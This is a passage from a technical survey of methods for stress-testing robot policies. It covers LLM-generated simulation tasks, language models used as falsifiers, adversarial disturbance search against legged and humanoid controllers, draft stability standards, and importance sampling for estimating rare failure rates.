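The language model writes each task as code, given the list of objects in the scene, example tasks, a library of goal predicates, and templates for the skill under test, such as counting or stacking. The pipeline checks that the code is valid, that it uses only permitted objects, and that any object meant to go inside a container fits with some clearance. If a check fails, the language model tries again with its original prompt, the faulty task and the error message.

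These checks catch floating apples and boxes too small for their contents. They do not show that the arm can reach an object, that the gripper can hold it, or that the goal predicates match the written instruction. A mismatch between the predicates and the instruction is easy to miss because the same language model writes both. If the model encodes "behind the bowl" incorrectly, the task may run without errors but count correct behaviour as failure.

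π0.5, the best of the policies Yang and colleagues tested, succeeded in 28.0% of trials on their published benchmark. They curated the benchmark's 120 tasks by hand, so that figure does not measure how policies perform on uncurated tasks from the pipeline.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a video of a real room instead of a theme. It converts the video into a simulated copy of the scene, then varies the objects, layout and tasks. It proposes tasks that suit the objects present and converts them into goals that the simulator can check. It can also generate demonstrations of these tasks. A demonstration that reaches the goal is stronger evidence than a stable scene, because it proves that the task can be completed.

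MESA generates varied tasks from skeletons that a researcher writes in Python. Each skeleton specifies the starting conditions, the steps of a demonstration and the goal predicates. The generator fills the skeleton with different objects and layouts, and adds other objects so that a policy needs the instruction to identify the task. This gives the researcher precise control over which combinations the training set contains, but the generator cannot produce a new kind of task without a skeleton for it.

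| Method | What it varies | How it chooses new cases | Targets one policy's failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERT, first batch | Wording | From the task label and a picture | No |
| ERT, later batches | Wording | From instructions that failed | Yes |
| Q-DIG | Wording | From instructions with mixed outcomes, in each style | Yes |
| DAERT | Wording | By training the writer on the robot's failures | Yes |
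| RoboLab | Scenes and tasks | From themes and skill categories | No |
| SimFoundry | Objects, layouts and tasks | From the contents of a real scene | No |
| MESA | Objects, layouts and combinations of tasks | From task skeletons and planned differences from the training data | No |

RoboLab includes a tool for analysing a particular policy. After rollouts under varied conditions, the tool trains a network to estimate which conditions, such as camera displacement, are associated with success or failure. These estimates show where the policy is weak, but RoboLab does not use them to guide the language model towards new scenes.

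A tester could put failed scenes into the language model's prompt, as ERT does with instructions. This could lead the model to write impossible tasks, because the policy always fails them, so the tester would need to confirm that a failed task can be done before adding it to the prompt.

### Language models as optimisers

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) presents LLM-Falsifier, a tool that uses a language model for numerical search in place of an optimiser such as CMA-ES. It looks for inputs that make a simulated car, aircraft or other controlled machine violate a requirement written in signal temporal logic.

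In one benchmark, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The tester controls ten numbers, seven that set the throttle at different times and three that set the brake. The prompt contains the requirement, the name and range of each input, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, it lists the inputs, the robustness value, the car's speed at several moments, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value. In this benchmark, the critical time is when the car was fastest within the 20 seconds.

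The language model proposes one new set of inputs, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the prompt. Suppose the first attempt applies full throttle at the first three control points and none after that. The car reaches a speed of 119.6 at the 20-second mark, which gives a robustness value of about 0.4. A numerical optimiser receives only this value. The language model's prompt also shows that the speed peaked at 20 seconds, so the model can infer that the car needs more throttle around that time. Full throttle throughout takes the car to 120.2 and violates the requirement.

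Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier, running on GPT-5 mini, with the tools in a 2025 competition. They ranked the tools by how many of ten runs found a violation, then by the average number of simulations in the successful runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, tying for first on two of them. The table shows some of its best and worst results.

| Requirement concerns | LLM-Falsifier | Best competition tool | Random inputs |
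|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed in the first 20 seconds | 10 of 10 runs, 1.0 simulation | 10 of 10, 4.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain of cars (the fifth requirement) | 10 of 10, 17.1 | 10 of 10, 31.4 | 10 of 10, 28.5 |
| Car's gear changes (one of four requirements) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 8.7 | 1 of 10, 923 |
| Neural-network controller | 1 of 10, 97 | 10 of 10, 2.0 | 10 of 10, 38.6 |
| Steam condenser | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 45.1 | 0 of 10 |

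On six requirements, the language model found a violation with its first simulation in every run. A numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation, but a language model starts with information such as the fact that throttle makes a car go faster. The speed violation requires nearly full throttle for 20 seconds, which random sampling will almost never produce.

A language model's knowledge helps less when an input's name does not reveal its effect. LLM-Falsifier found no violation on four requirements and did worse than random inputs on the neural-network controller. It might have found more with a larger budget, since Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped it after 100 simulations to save money, while the competition allowed 1,500. But the limit does not fully explain the gap, because the best competition tool, FReaK, needed fewer than 50 simulations on average for each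 of those four requirements. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system from its simulations and calculates which inputs should come closest to a violation.

The benchmarks did not include a robot arm with a learned policy. A language model could probably guess that a heavy, slippery object is hard to grip, which could reduce the number of simulations needed to search over friction and mass. It would have more trouble predicting that a VLA will fail because the camera has moved slightly or because the instruction has changed from "locate the soda can" to "extend your arm". These failures depend on what the policy learned, so common sense about objects does little to predict them. A language model could propose the first few scenes, and an optimiser such as CMA-ES could continue the search from the results.

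### Repeating familiar cases

A language model asked for many scenes of messy counters may keep using the same mugs and plates. Checks for stability and valid code will accept all of these scenes, so a large generated set can be much less varied than its size suggests.

ERT and Q-DIG both generate several batches of instructions and keep the most varied one, but this compares instructions only within a batch. Q-DIG's eight styles do more to keep instructions varied across rounds, but they limit the search to styles that its designers listed. The designers took five from Karnik and colleagues and added three after looking at instructions that had caused failures. Q-DIG has no separate cell for other kinds of wording, such as an instruction that corrects itself halfway through.

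A scene that is new to the test set can also resemble the policy's training data. MESA addresses this by giving every training demonstration and every test a unique scene, and by keeping some object categories out of its training set. This ensures that the tests are new only relative to the data MESA supplies. A policy such as π0.5 has already trained on large collections of robot data. Wilcox and colleagues point out that one such collection, DROID, is so large, and its coverage so uncertain, that it is hard to construct a test that is certain to be absent from it.

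The competition problems given to LLM-Falsifier are public, so GPT-5 mini, the language model that proposes the tests, may have seen descriptions of them, or even solutions, during training. A tester could check whether this affects the results by changing a problem's details, such as the car's gear ratios and speed limit, and seeing whether the model still finds a violation as quickly. Replacing "throttle" and "speed" with neutral labels would separately show how much the model relies on the names.

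## Disturbance search against legged and humanoid controllers

An automated search can test balance more easily than household work. A program can detect a fall from the simulator's state, for instance by checking whether any part of the robot except its feet has touched the ground. Most disturbances are forces or sensor errors, which a tester can measure and limit. Simulation is also fast, because a controller that relies on joint and balance sensors needs no camera images. In *HANDOFF*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid controller on 4,096 simulated robots at once.

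Searching for disturbance sequences is hard because there are so many possible ones. A controller that acts 50 times a second can be disturbed 500 times in ten seconds. One way to shrink the problem is to hold the disturbance constant for the whole rollout. Another is to train a second policy, called an adversary, to observe the robot and pick the next disturbance.

### Weak joints and uneven legs

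In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) multiplied the torque (turning force) at each joint by its own constant factor, as a worn or badly modelled motor might. A scenario for a robot with eight joints was therefore a list of eight numbers. They searched these lists with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the differences between old ones. Errors of up to 30% sharply reduced the walking reward for Ant, a simple simulated four-legged robot, but even errors of up to 50% made no difference for the two-legged Humanoid.

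*Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) used the same kind of search to alter the robot's body. Changing the lengths of a two-legged walker's parts by at most 5% cut its reward by 82%. The search made the right leg longer and the left leg shorter. Humanoid lost much of its reward when lengths or thicknesses changed by 1%, and nearly all of it at 10%.

The same simulated body therefore looked robust in one study and fragile in the other, although each study trained its own controller. A robot that tolerates weak joints may still fall because of a slightly long leg. The joint result is also less certain for Humanoid than for Ant, because differential evolution did no better than random search on Humanoid and may have missed a harmful combination.

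### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe the problem as a Markov decision process, the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Here the agent is the tester's program, its actions are the disturbances, and the robot under test is part of the agent's surroundings. After each step, the agent receives one of three rewards:

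| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot has failed | 0 |
| Time has run out without a failure | −α − β × (distance from failure) |
| The rollout continues | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The logarithm of a probability is negative and closer to zero for more likely disturbances. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total for a rollout that ends in failure measures how likely the whole sequence was. The penalty α is large enough that an unlikely failure still scores better than no failure. The β term guides the agent toward failures by rewarding near misses. In one example, the system under test balances a pole on a moving cart while the agent pushes the cart, with α = 10,000 and β = 1,000.

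Suppose the sideways pushes on a robot are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 newtons (N). The agent's penalty for a push of F newtons is then F²/800, plus a constant that is the same for every sequence of equal length. One push of 80 N adds 8 to the penalty, while four pushes of 20 N add 2 in total. The four small pushes are therefore about 400 times as likely (e⁶), and the search favors them if both sequences would topple the robot. The method can thus find well-timed small pushes that a tester who only tries harder ones would miss.

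If the agent finds the most likely failure, no other failure is more likely. But Koren and colleagues caution that the agent can settle on a sequence that is only locally optimal, and that the method needs accurate models of everything in the scenario. In a kitchen, these models would have to include how often someone bumps into the robot, how hard, and at what point in its stride.

### A learned adversary against a quadruped

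Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, avoided the need for probabilities by setting limits instead. Their adversary can use any disturbance within a range that field experience suggests is realistic, and it earns no extra reward for choosing likely ones. It attacks ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in three ways. It pushes the robot, it changes the walking commands, and it adds errors to the robot's estimate of its own orientation. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to maximise:

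E[Σ γᵗ(−alive + hints)] − λ × (‖θ₁‖∞ × ‖θ₂‖∞ × …)

The term "alive" is 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary gains by causing a failure quickly. The discount γ makes later steps count for less. The hints reward the adversary for tilting the robot, shaking it and driving its motors past their torque limits, so it can learn before it causes its first fall. Without the hints for tilting and shaking, training took 650 iterations instead of 240.

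Shi and colleagues also tried the standard approach of giving the adversary the robot's training reward with the sign reversed. This adversary never made the robot fall. The robot's reward contains many penalties for walking badly, and a fall ends them, so the adversary earned more reward by keeping the robot upright and making it walk poorly.

The last part of the formula is the smoothness penalty. Without it, the adversary tends to flip between its largest positive and negative outputs, whereas real errors in a robot's orientation estimate drift more gradually. θ₁, θ₂, … are the weights in each layer of the adversary's network, and ‖θ‖∞ measures their size. The product of these sizes limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which is how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly. Keeping the product small makes the disturbance change smoothly as the robot moves.

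Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with standard push tests on a simple controller walking on flat ground at 0.4 m/s, with pushes of up to 100 N along each axis. The standard tests were a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the four caused a failure in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary succeeded every time. A thousand trials without a failure suggest that fewer than about 0.3% of such random pushes topple the robot, but the adversary's success shows that well-chosen pushes of the same strength can.

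The adversary could change its push at every control step and read the robot's joint sensors, but these advantages do not explain the whole gap. For a contest against human testers, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that had no joint readings and could act only five times a second. It still made the robot fall in 1.4 seconds on average, although it could also change the walking commands.

### Combined disturbances and physical trials

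The second target was a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win DARPA's underground robotics competition. The adversary could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, add up to 3 degrees of orientation error and apply up to 15 N to each foot. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. Within these limits, no single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did, so testing each type separately would have found no failures.

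The adversary could also exploit the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before making it fall, but on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot.

Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the simulated forces on a physical robot, so they ran the physical trials with only false commands and orientation errors. The robot lost its balance in both simulation and the laboratory with errors of up to 3 degrees, but stayed up in both with errors of up to 2 degrees. In the laboratory, a safety stop prevented it from hitting the floor. Motion-capture measurements showed that the robot's real orientation error reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so the 3-degree limit was realistic. A robot will often have an error of this size, but it will rarely encounter the worst possible sequence of errors together with the worst possible commands.

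### Attack, retrain and attack again

A developer can mix the adversary's disturbances into the robot's training. To show what this fixes, Shi and colleagues first trained an adversary that could push the simple controller towards only one side. It made the robot fall, and they retrained the controller against it. They then trained a new adversary that could push towards either side. This one also made the robot fall, mainly by pushing in the direction the first had not been allowed to use.

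In a related experiment, the adversary was unrestricted. The controller had trained only with pushes from roughly the front or back, so it was weak against pushes from either side. The first adversary exploited the weakness on one side, and retraining made the robot sturdier there but left it vulnerable on the other. A second adversary found the remaining weakness, and a second round of retraining reduced it.

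The first adversary did not attack the other side because a single training run tends to settle on one strategy that works. Shi and colleagues found other kinds of failure by changing the weights of the hints. One adversary made the robot's body hit its front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor.

After similar retraining of the competition controller, new adversaries could not make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the controller cannot fall. A longer search, or one that disturbed the robot's terrain map, might find a failure. Shi and colleagues left the map's 208 measurements out of their attacks because reinforcement learning may not be the best way to search so many at once.

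### Attacking a humanoid only when it is vulnerable

A robot trained against constant adversarial attacks can learn to always expect them and adopt a cautious gait, which makes it worse at walking when nothing disturbs it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* by penalising the adversary for each attack. They used the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints.

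At every step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and sets a switch b to 1 (attack) or 0 (wait). It maximises its reward for destabilising the robot minus λ × Σb, where λ is the penalty for each step it attacks. The disturbances include errors in the sensors, terrain map and motor commands, and changes in joint torque. In one simulated rollout, the adversary waited while the robot crossed flat ground and attacked briefly when the robot began to climb stairs. The penalty needs tuning, and performance in the whole-body tests was best at λ = 0.1, because a lower penalty led to indiscriminate attacks and a much higher one led to too few.

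Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and training the robot. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on random disturbances, a common technique called domain randomisation, and one trained without disturbances. The random disturbances had the same limits as the adversary's.

| Disturbances in training | Success under random disturbances | Success under attack |
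|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A developer who saw only the 94.4% from the random test in the middle row would have no reason to suspect that an adversary with the same limits could defeat the policy every time. The 95.7% in the bottom row is harder to interpret, because a policy can learn to resist the adversary it trained with and remain weak elsewhere, as the quadruped did. The strongest evidence would come from testing the finished policy against a new adversary trained to defeat it.

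In physical trials without an adversary, the robot attempted each of five kinds of terrain 20 times per policy. The selectively trained policy succeeded in 90 of its 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the policy trained on random disturbances. The largest gains were on stairs (from 45% to 85%) and slopes (from 55% to 90%). Adversarial training therefore also reduced ordinary trips and slips, at least on this robot and course.

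### Fixed push tests

To show robustness, many humanoid papers report random pushes of increasing strength or show the robot surviving a kick. *HWC-Loco* (Lin, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports both. Yang and colleagues tested HANDOFF by suddenly changing the simulated robot's speed every one to three seconds, by up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. All versions of the controller stayed upright when the pushes were four times as strong, so Yang and colleagues compared them using pushes six times as strong, or up to 3 m/s. A separate test of each version started the robot on the ground.

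| Version of the controller | Stayed upright at six times the normal push | Got up from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41% | 0% |
| With rewards for balance | 55% | 0% |
| With training in getting up | 74% | 49.8% |
| With both | 95% | 89.6% |
| Trained on pushes of six times the normal strength | 66% | 0% |

These tests are good for comparing versions of one controller because every version received the same pushes. They also measure staying upright separately from getting back up, and they showed that training on very strong pushes made the robot harder to topple but did not teach it to stand up again.

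Random pushes test how a robot copes with a typical push of a given size, but they do not identify the smallest push that would topple it, and they rarely hit the worst moment in a stride. They also leave out combinations, such as a light push while the robot's tilt estimate is wrong. Tests of the two-legged robot Cassie showed that surviving a strong push does not guarantee surviving a weaker one.

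### Different adversaries set different tests

Shi and colleagues suggest measuring robustness with an adversary that pushes the robot. They lowered the limit on the pushes until the robot stayed up, and recorded the smallest limit at which it still fell. By this measure, training with random disturbances made their controller more robust, and retraining against an adversary improved it further.

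But each controller faced a different adversary, trained against that controller. If one adversary trained badly, the robot it was tested on would look sturdier than it is. Using a single adversary for both robots would also make the comparison unfair, because it would have learned to exploit the weaknesses of only the robot it trained on. It may not run on the second robot at all if the joints and sensors differ.

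Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, proved that no order of testing is best for every robot. Suppose a tester can push from the left or the right, and there are four equally likely robots. One never falls, one falls only when pushed from the left, one falls only when pushed from the right, and one falls either way. Whichever push the tester tries first topples two of the four. The theorem extends this to any set of scenarios, provided every conceivable behaviour of the robot is equally likely.

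Real robots do not meet that condition, since a robot that falls under a 50 N force will usually fall under 60 N too. Adversarial search can therefore beat random testing in practice, but its advantage depends on assumptions that may not hold for every robot.

Weng and colleagues tested two walking controllers for the Cassie robot in simulation, with pushes of up to 40 N forwards or backwards and 20 N sideways. The first controller was most vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, while the second was weak in a different direction. A test that began with rear-left pushes would therefore find falls sooner with the first controller and make it look worse. In one condition, as the robot slowed down at 0.2 m/s, it withstood a sideways push of 20 N under the first controller but fell at 10 N.

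Weng and colleagues then let Cassie switch at random between the two controllers and tested it with two sets of pushes, each covering a different part of the range. Cassie fell in 17% of runs with one set and 10% with the other. If two companies had published these figures for the same robot, a buyer might have wrongly concluded that one company's robot was much safer.

Failure rates also don't show which of two adversaries is tougher, because each may cause failures that the other misses. Weng and colleagues instead compare the sets of starting conditions from which the robot almost never fails. When two robots are similar enough to share an adversary, a simpler precaution is to train one adversary against each robot, with the same limits and amount of training, and then run both adversaries on both robots.

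### Stability tests in the standards

A standard can make results comparable by requiring the same test for every robot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review by members. It covers robots with legs or wheels, with or without arms, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not household robots. According to ISO's summary, the standard will deal with all significant hazards, but the summary includes no push test or pass mark.

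According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group wants measurable stability metrics and test methods for robots that balance actively. Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the group also wants tests of how robots behave when they fall.

Some standards already measure movement. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports on a new international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. They include a common simulation platform on which every company's robot faces the same scenes under the same rules (*Beijing Daily*, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). They also require a stable walking speed of at least 1 m/s on flat ground without a load.

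A common platform removes the problem of unequal adversaries, but developers can train for a test they know in advance. A standard could require a fixed test for comparing robots and also require that an independent laboratory search for falls the test misses.

### When the humanoid uses its hands

A humanoid that carries things can lose its balance because of its own task. Suppose a 35 kg robot holds a 5 kg box whose centre is 40 cm in front of the robot's centre of mass, and leans back slightly to keep the combined centre of mass over its feet. If the box slips from its grip, the centre of mass the robot must balance suddenly shifts back by 5 cm (5 × 0.4 ÷ 40 = 0.05 m). If the robot's heels were 10 cm behind the combined centre of mass, that shift halves the margin. The robot may need to step back, and a chair behind it could block the step.

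Reaching alone can make a humanoid robot fall or drift. Yang and colleagues tested five humanoid controllers by having them move both wrists to random targets around the body, without pushing the robot. The share of trials in which the robot neither fell nor drifted more than 25 cm ranged from 26.1% to 96.2% across controllers. The lowest figures may be partly due to the test setup, because four of the controllers needed an adapter to accept wrist targets.

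The adversary's limits are harder to set when the task involves objects. A tester can cap an outside push at 100 N, but the disturbance from a dropped box depends on the box's weight and the robot's grip and posture. The search therefore has to cover the scene as well as the timing. A tester could use an optimiser such as CMA-ES to set the box's weight, its friction and the position of a chair, and a learned adversary to control when the box slips.

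Checking only for falls is also no longer enough. In 2,500 simulated trials of five tasks, HANDOFF never fell, but its success rate ranged from 67.2% to 100% across tasks. In one task, the robot picked up the object in 99.8% of trials but completed the carrying stage in only 72.4%. An adversary rewarded only for falls would have missed these failures. The trials also could not show whether a slipping load would topple the robot, because the simulation did not model the forces that hold an object in the gripper.

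The tester also has to decide which failure matters more. A robot that drops a pan of hot water to keep its balance passes a fall test, and one that holds on to the pan and falls may do more harm. If the adversary is rewarded only for causing falls, retraining against it could teach the robot to drop the pan. The specification needs rules for the load and nearby people as well as the robot's posture. Checking those rules brings back the oracle problems of household tasks, which tests of balance alone avoid.

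## Estimating the probability of a rare failure by importance sampling

A search can show that a robot sometimes drops transparent cups, but not how often an owner should expect this. Random testing can measure the failure rate, but it takes too many rollouts when failures are rare. Importance sampling needs far fewer because the tester deliberately runs many dangerous scenes and then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. The correction works only if the tester knows how often each scene occurs in real use.

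### The weighted average

Let p(x) be the nominal probability of scenario x, and let F be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it does not. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q instead of p. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure rate unchanged:

P_fail = Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so n rollouts give the estimate

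P_fail ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is the importance weight. If the tester runs a scene 500 times as often as it really occurs, each failure in that scene counts as 1/500 of a failure.

For the estimate to be unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repeated tests, the proposal q(x) must give a positive probability to every failing scenario that can occur (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). If q(x) is zero for some of these scenarios, their failures never enter the sum, and more rollouts will not correct the estimate.

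Suppose one rollout in 1,000 involves a transparent cup, the robot fails in half of those rollouts, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 0.0005. A tester who puts a transparent cup in half of all test rollouts weights each transparent-cup rollout by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

| | Random testing | Transparent cup in half the rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rollout fails | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
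| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.002 |
| Variance per rollout | 0.0005 | 0.00000075 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 rollouts | 0.5 | 250 |
| Relative error after 1,000 rollouts | 141% | 5.5% |

Both methods give the right failure probability on average, since 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005. But the extra cups make the variance about 670 times smaller, so random testing would need about 670,000 rollouts to match the precision of these 1,000.

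The best possible proposal samples only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs:

q*(x) = p(x)F(x)/P_fail

Under q*, every rollout fails with a weight of exactly P_fail, so a single rollout gives the answer. Building q* requires already knowing P_fail and every failing scenario, so practical methods try to approximate it. The output of a falsification search makes a poor proposal on its own because the search favours the most severe failures rather than the most common ones, which q* favours.

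### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose that wet cups are as common as transparent ones and cause failures as often, which doubles the true rate to 0.001. The tester has not thought of wet cups, so they appear in only one in 10,000 rollouts drawn from the proposal. The proposal still meets the coverage condition, so the estimate is unbiased.

About 90% of 1,000-rollout tests will contain no wet cup (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). In another 5%, a wet cup appears but the robot doesn't fail. In both cases, the tester reports a failure rate of about 0.0005, half the true value, with an error bar of about 5.5%. In most of the remaining tests, the robot fails once with a wet cup. That failure has a weight of 0.001/0.0001 = 10, which raises the estimate to 0.0105, about ten times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over all tests, but almost none of them is close to it.

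The variance of this estimate is about five times that of random testing. In *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) warn that a badly chosen proposal can increase the variance in this way. They avoid having to design a proposal by using a Markov chain that moves from one failing set of disturbances to another. Their method needs no tuning, but it requires the noise distributions to be known and independent of the robot's state.

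A common protection is to draw a fixed share α of the scenarios from the nominal distribution. Owen (2018) shows in *Monte Carlo* that this "defensive mixture" keeps every weight below 1/α. If half the scenarios come from p and half from the tester's proposal, the weight of a wet-cup failure drops from 10 to 1.8, and the variance falls to roughly that of random testing. But about three in four tests of 1,000 rollouts will still contain no wet-cup failure.

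For failures the tester knows about, Owen recommends a mixture with one component for each. Owen and colleagues used this approach for a model of an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. A robot tester could build the components from a quality diversity archive, which holds many kinds of failure, and keep a nominal component for the kinds the archive lacks. The test would still need fresh rollouts, because the scenes in the archive were selected partly for having failed.

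### Learning where to sample

Adaptive methods learn the proposal from earlier rollouts. The best known is the cross-entropy method, which Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. It draws a batch of scenarios, ranks them by how close each came to failure, and temporarily treats a fixed share of the worst as failures. It then refits the proposal to those scenarios, using their importance weights, and repeats with a stricter failure threshold until it reaches the real one.

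In a simple example, a robot falls when it is pushed forwards with more than 100 newtons. Pushes follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 20 N, so a push that strong occurs about once in 3.5 million. The method starts from this distribution and keeps the strongest 10% of pushes, which are above 26 N. Their average is 35 N, so the next proposal is centred there. The strongest 10% of the new batch are above 61 N, and the centre moves to 66 N and then to 96 N. With the proposal centred at 96 N, about 42% of pushes exceed 100 N, so the tester can estimate the failure rate from a few hundred rollouts.

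CMA-ES, the optimiser in several of the searches described earlier, also shifts a bell curve towards its best samples. Unlike CMA-ES, the cross-entropy method uses importance weights, which shift its proposal towards probable failures. The cross-entropy method also needs a graded measure of failure, because it cannot rank a batch of rollouts that are all recorded only as passes.

A single bell curve can also settle on one kind of failure. If the robot falls forwards and backwards equally easily, a batch that happens to contain slightly more strong forward pushes can shift the curve forwards permanently. Owen gives a two-variable example in which this happens to the cross-entropy method, and the resulting estimate is about half the true probability.

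Delecki and colleagues found the same error in a simulated pendulum that a controller had to hold upright against random twists. The pendulum could fall left or right, but the cross-entropy proposal learned to topple it in only one direction. The true failure rate was about 2 in 100,000. Over ten trials of 50,000 rollouts, the estimates averaged 54% below that rate and varied by only about 5 percentage points, so a tester who repeated the trial would have got nearly the same wrong answer.

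In the Bayesian method introduced earlier, Moss and colleagues use a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the system under test that takes little compute to run. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which estimates the probability of failure at any untested point and the uncertainty of that estimate. They alternate among three rules for choosing the next tests. The first picks points where the model is most uncertain, the second picks points on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and the third samples the predicted failure region in proportion to p. The first two rules initially favour probable scenarios, but this preference gradually fades so that the tests eventually cover the whole space.

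Importance sampling then runs on the surrogate, where each sample takes almost no computation. This works with pass-or-fail results and needs orders of magnitude fewer real tests than random sampling. But it measures the surrogate's failure rate, so if the surrogate predicts success in a region where the robot fails, drawing more samples from it won't correct the error. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of tests, and the runway example had only two variables. The certification company DNV, in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, describes a safer procedure in which a surrogate finds the likely failure region, the tester targets it, and a statistical test then certifies the resulting failure probability.

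### Long tasks and effective sample size

When disturbances can occur at every moment of a rollout, the weight of the whole rollout is a product:

w = [d(x₁)/q(x₁)] × [d(x₂)/q(x₂)] × … × [d(x_T)/q(x_T)]

Here d is the nominal probability of a disturbance and q is its probability under the proposal. Both can depend on the robot's current state. The simulator's physics cancels out because it is the same under both distributions, so the tester does not need a formula for it, as Corso, Kim and colleagues point out.

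Products of many ratios spread out quickly. A few rollouts end up with enormous weights and the rest with almost none. The effective sample size measures how bad this is:

n_e = (Σw)²/Σw²

If all n weights are equal, n_e equals n. If one rollout has nearly all the weight, n_e is close to 1.

Owen illustrates this with a software project of ten tasks, each of random length. The project takes about 18 days on average, and Owen estimates how often it takes more than 70. Plain sampling produced two such delays in 10,000 runs. When Owen made every task four times as long on average, the effective sample size of 10,000 runs was 4.9, and one run had 43% of the weight. Lengthening one task divides the effective sample size by about 2.3 on average, so lengthening all ten divides it by about 3,900. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks whose delays hold up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, the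 effective sample size was 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with an error of about 1%. The plain sampling estimate of 2 in 10,000 was about six times too high.

A robot controller that acts 50 times a second encounters far more than ten random events. Suppose each of 500 steps brings a random push with a standard deviation of 20 N, and the tester adds a steady 2 N to every push. This hardly changes any one step, but over the whole rollout it divides the effective sample size by e⁵, or about 150, so 10,000 rollouts give an effective sample size of about 67. Adding 4 N divides it by e²⁰, or about 490 million, and a single rollout dominates the result. The tester could instead add 20 N at five well-chosen moments, which would reduce the effective sample size by the same factor as adding 2 N at every step.

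The formula treats a rollout's weight as unrelated to its outcome, but Owen notes that the two are linked. For a failure rate, applying the formula to only the failing rollouts is more informative. In the test that missed the wet cups, the 250 failures all have the same weight, so n_e is 250, which seems adequate. Adding one wet-cup failure, with its weight of 10, reduces n_e to 1.1. A low n_e is therefore a reliable warning, but the test may have missed some kinds of failure even when n_e is high.

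Choosing the right moments requires a proposal that responds to the robot's state. Let V(s) be the probability that the robot will eventually fail from state s. Corso and colleagues derive the ideal rule for the case in which each disturbance fully determines the next state, s′. The tester should choose it with probability

q(x | s) = d(x | s) × V(s′)/V(s)

Suppose each disturbance is sampled with its original probability multiplied by V(s′)/V(s), where V is the probability of eventual failure from a state, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. Disturbances that make failure more likely are then sampled more often, and each step has an importance weight of V(s)/V(s′). When these weights are multiplied over a failing rollout, every V cancels except the starting state's, because V is 1 at failure. Every failing rollout therefore has the same weight, equal to the failure rate, however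 long the task is. V is unknown in practice, but any reasonable approximation makes the spread of the weights grow more slowly with task length.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) learns V during testing, updating it after every step. The method was tested on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid with moving lava and failed about 4 times in 1,000. It settled on the right failure rate after about 550 runs, compared with 19,300 for random testing. That is a 35-fold reduction in runs, but the runs were longer, so the reduction in simulated steps was about ninefold.

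Delecki and colleagues train a network to output a normal distribution for the next disturbance, given the current state, without using V. They keep a set of simulated rollouts and repeatedly propose replacing each one with a new rollout from the network. The new rollout is more likely to replace the old one if it is a relatively likely failure that the network rarely produces. The network then trains on the updated set. The method gives near misses partial credit so that training can start before it has found any failures.

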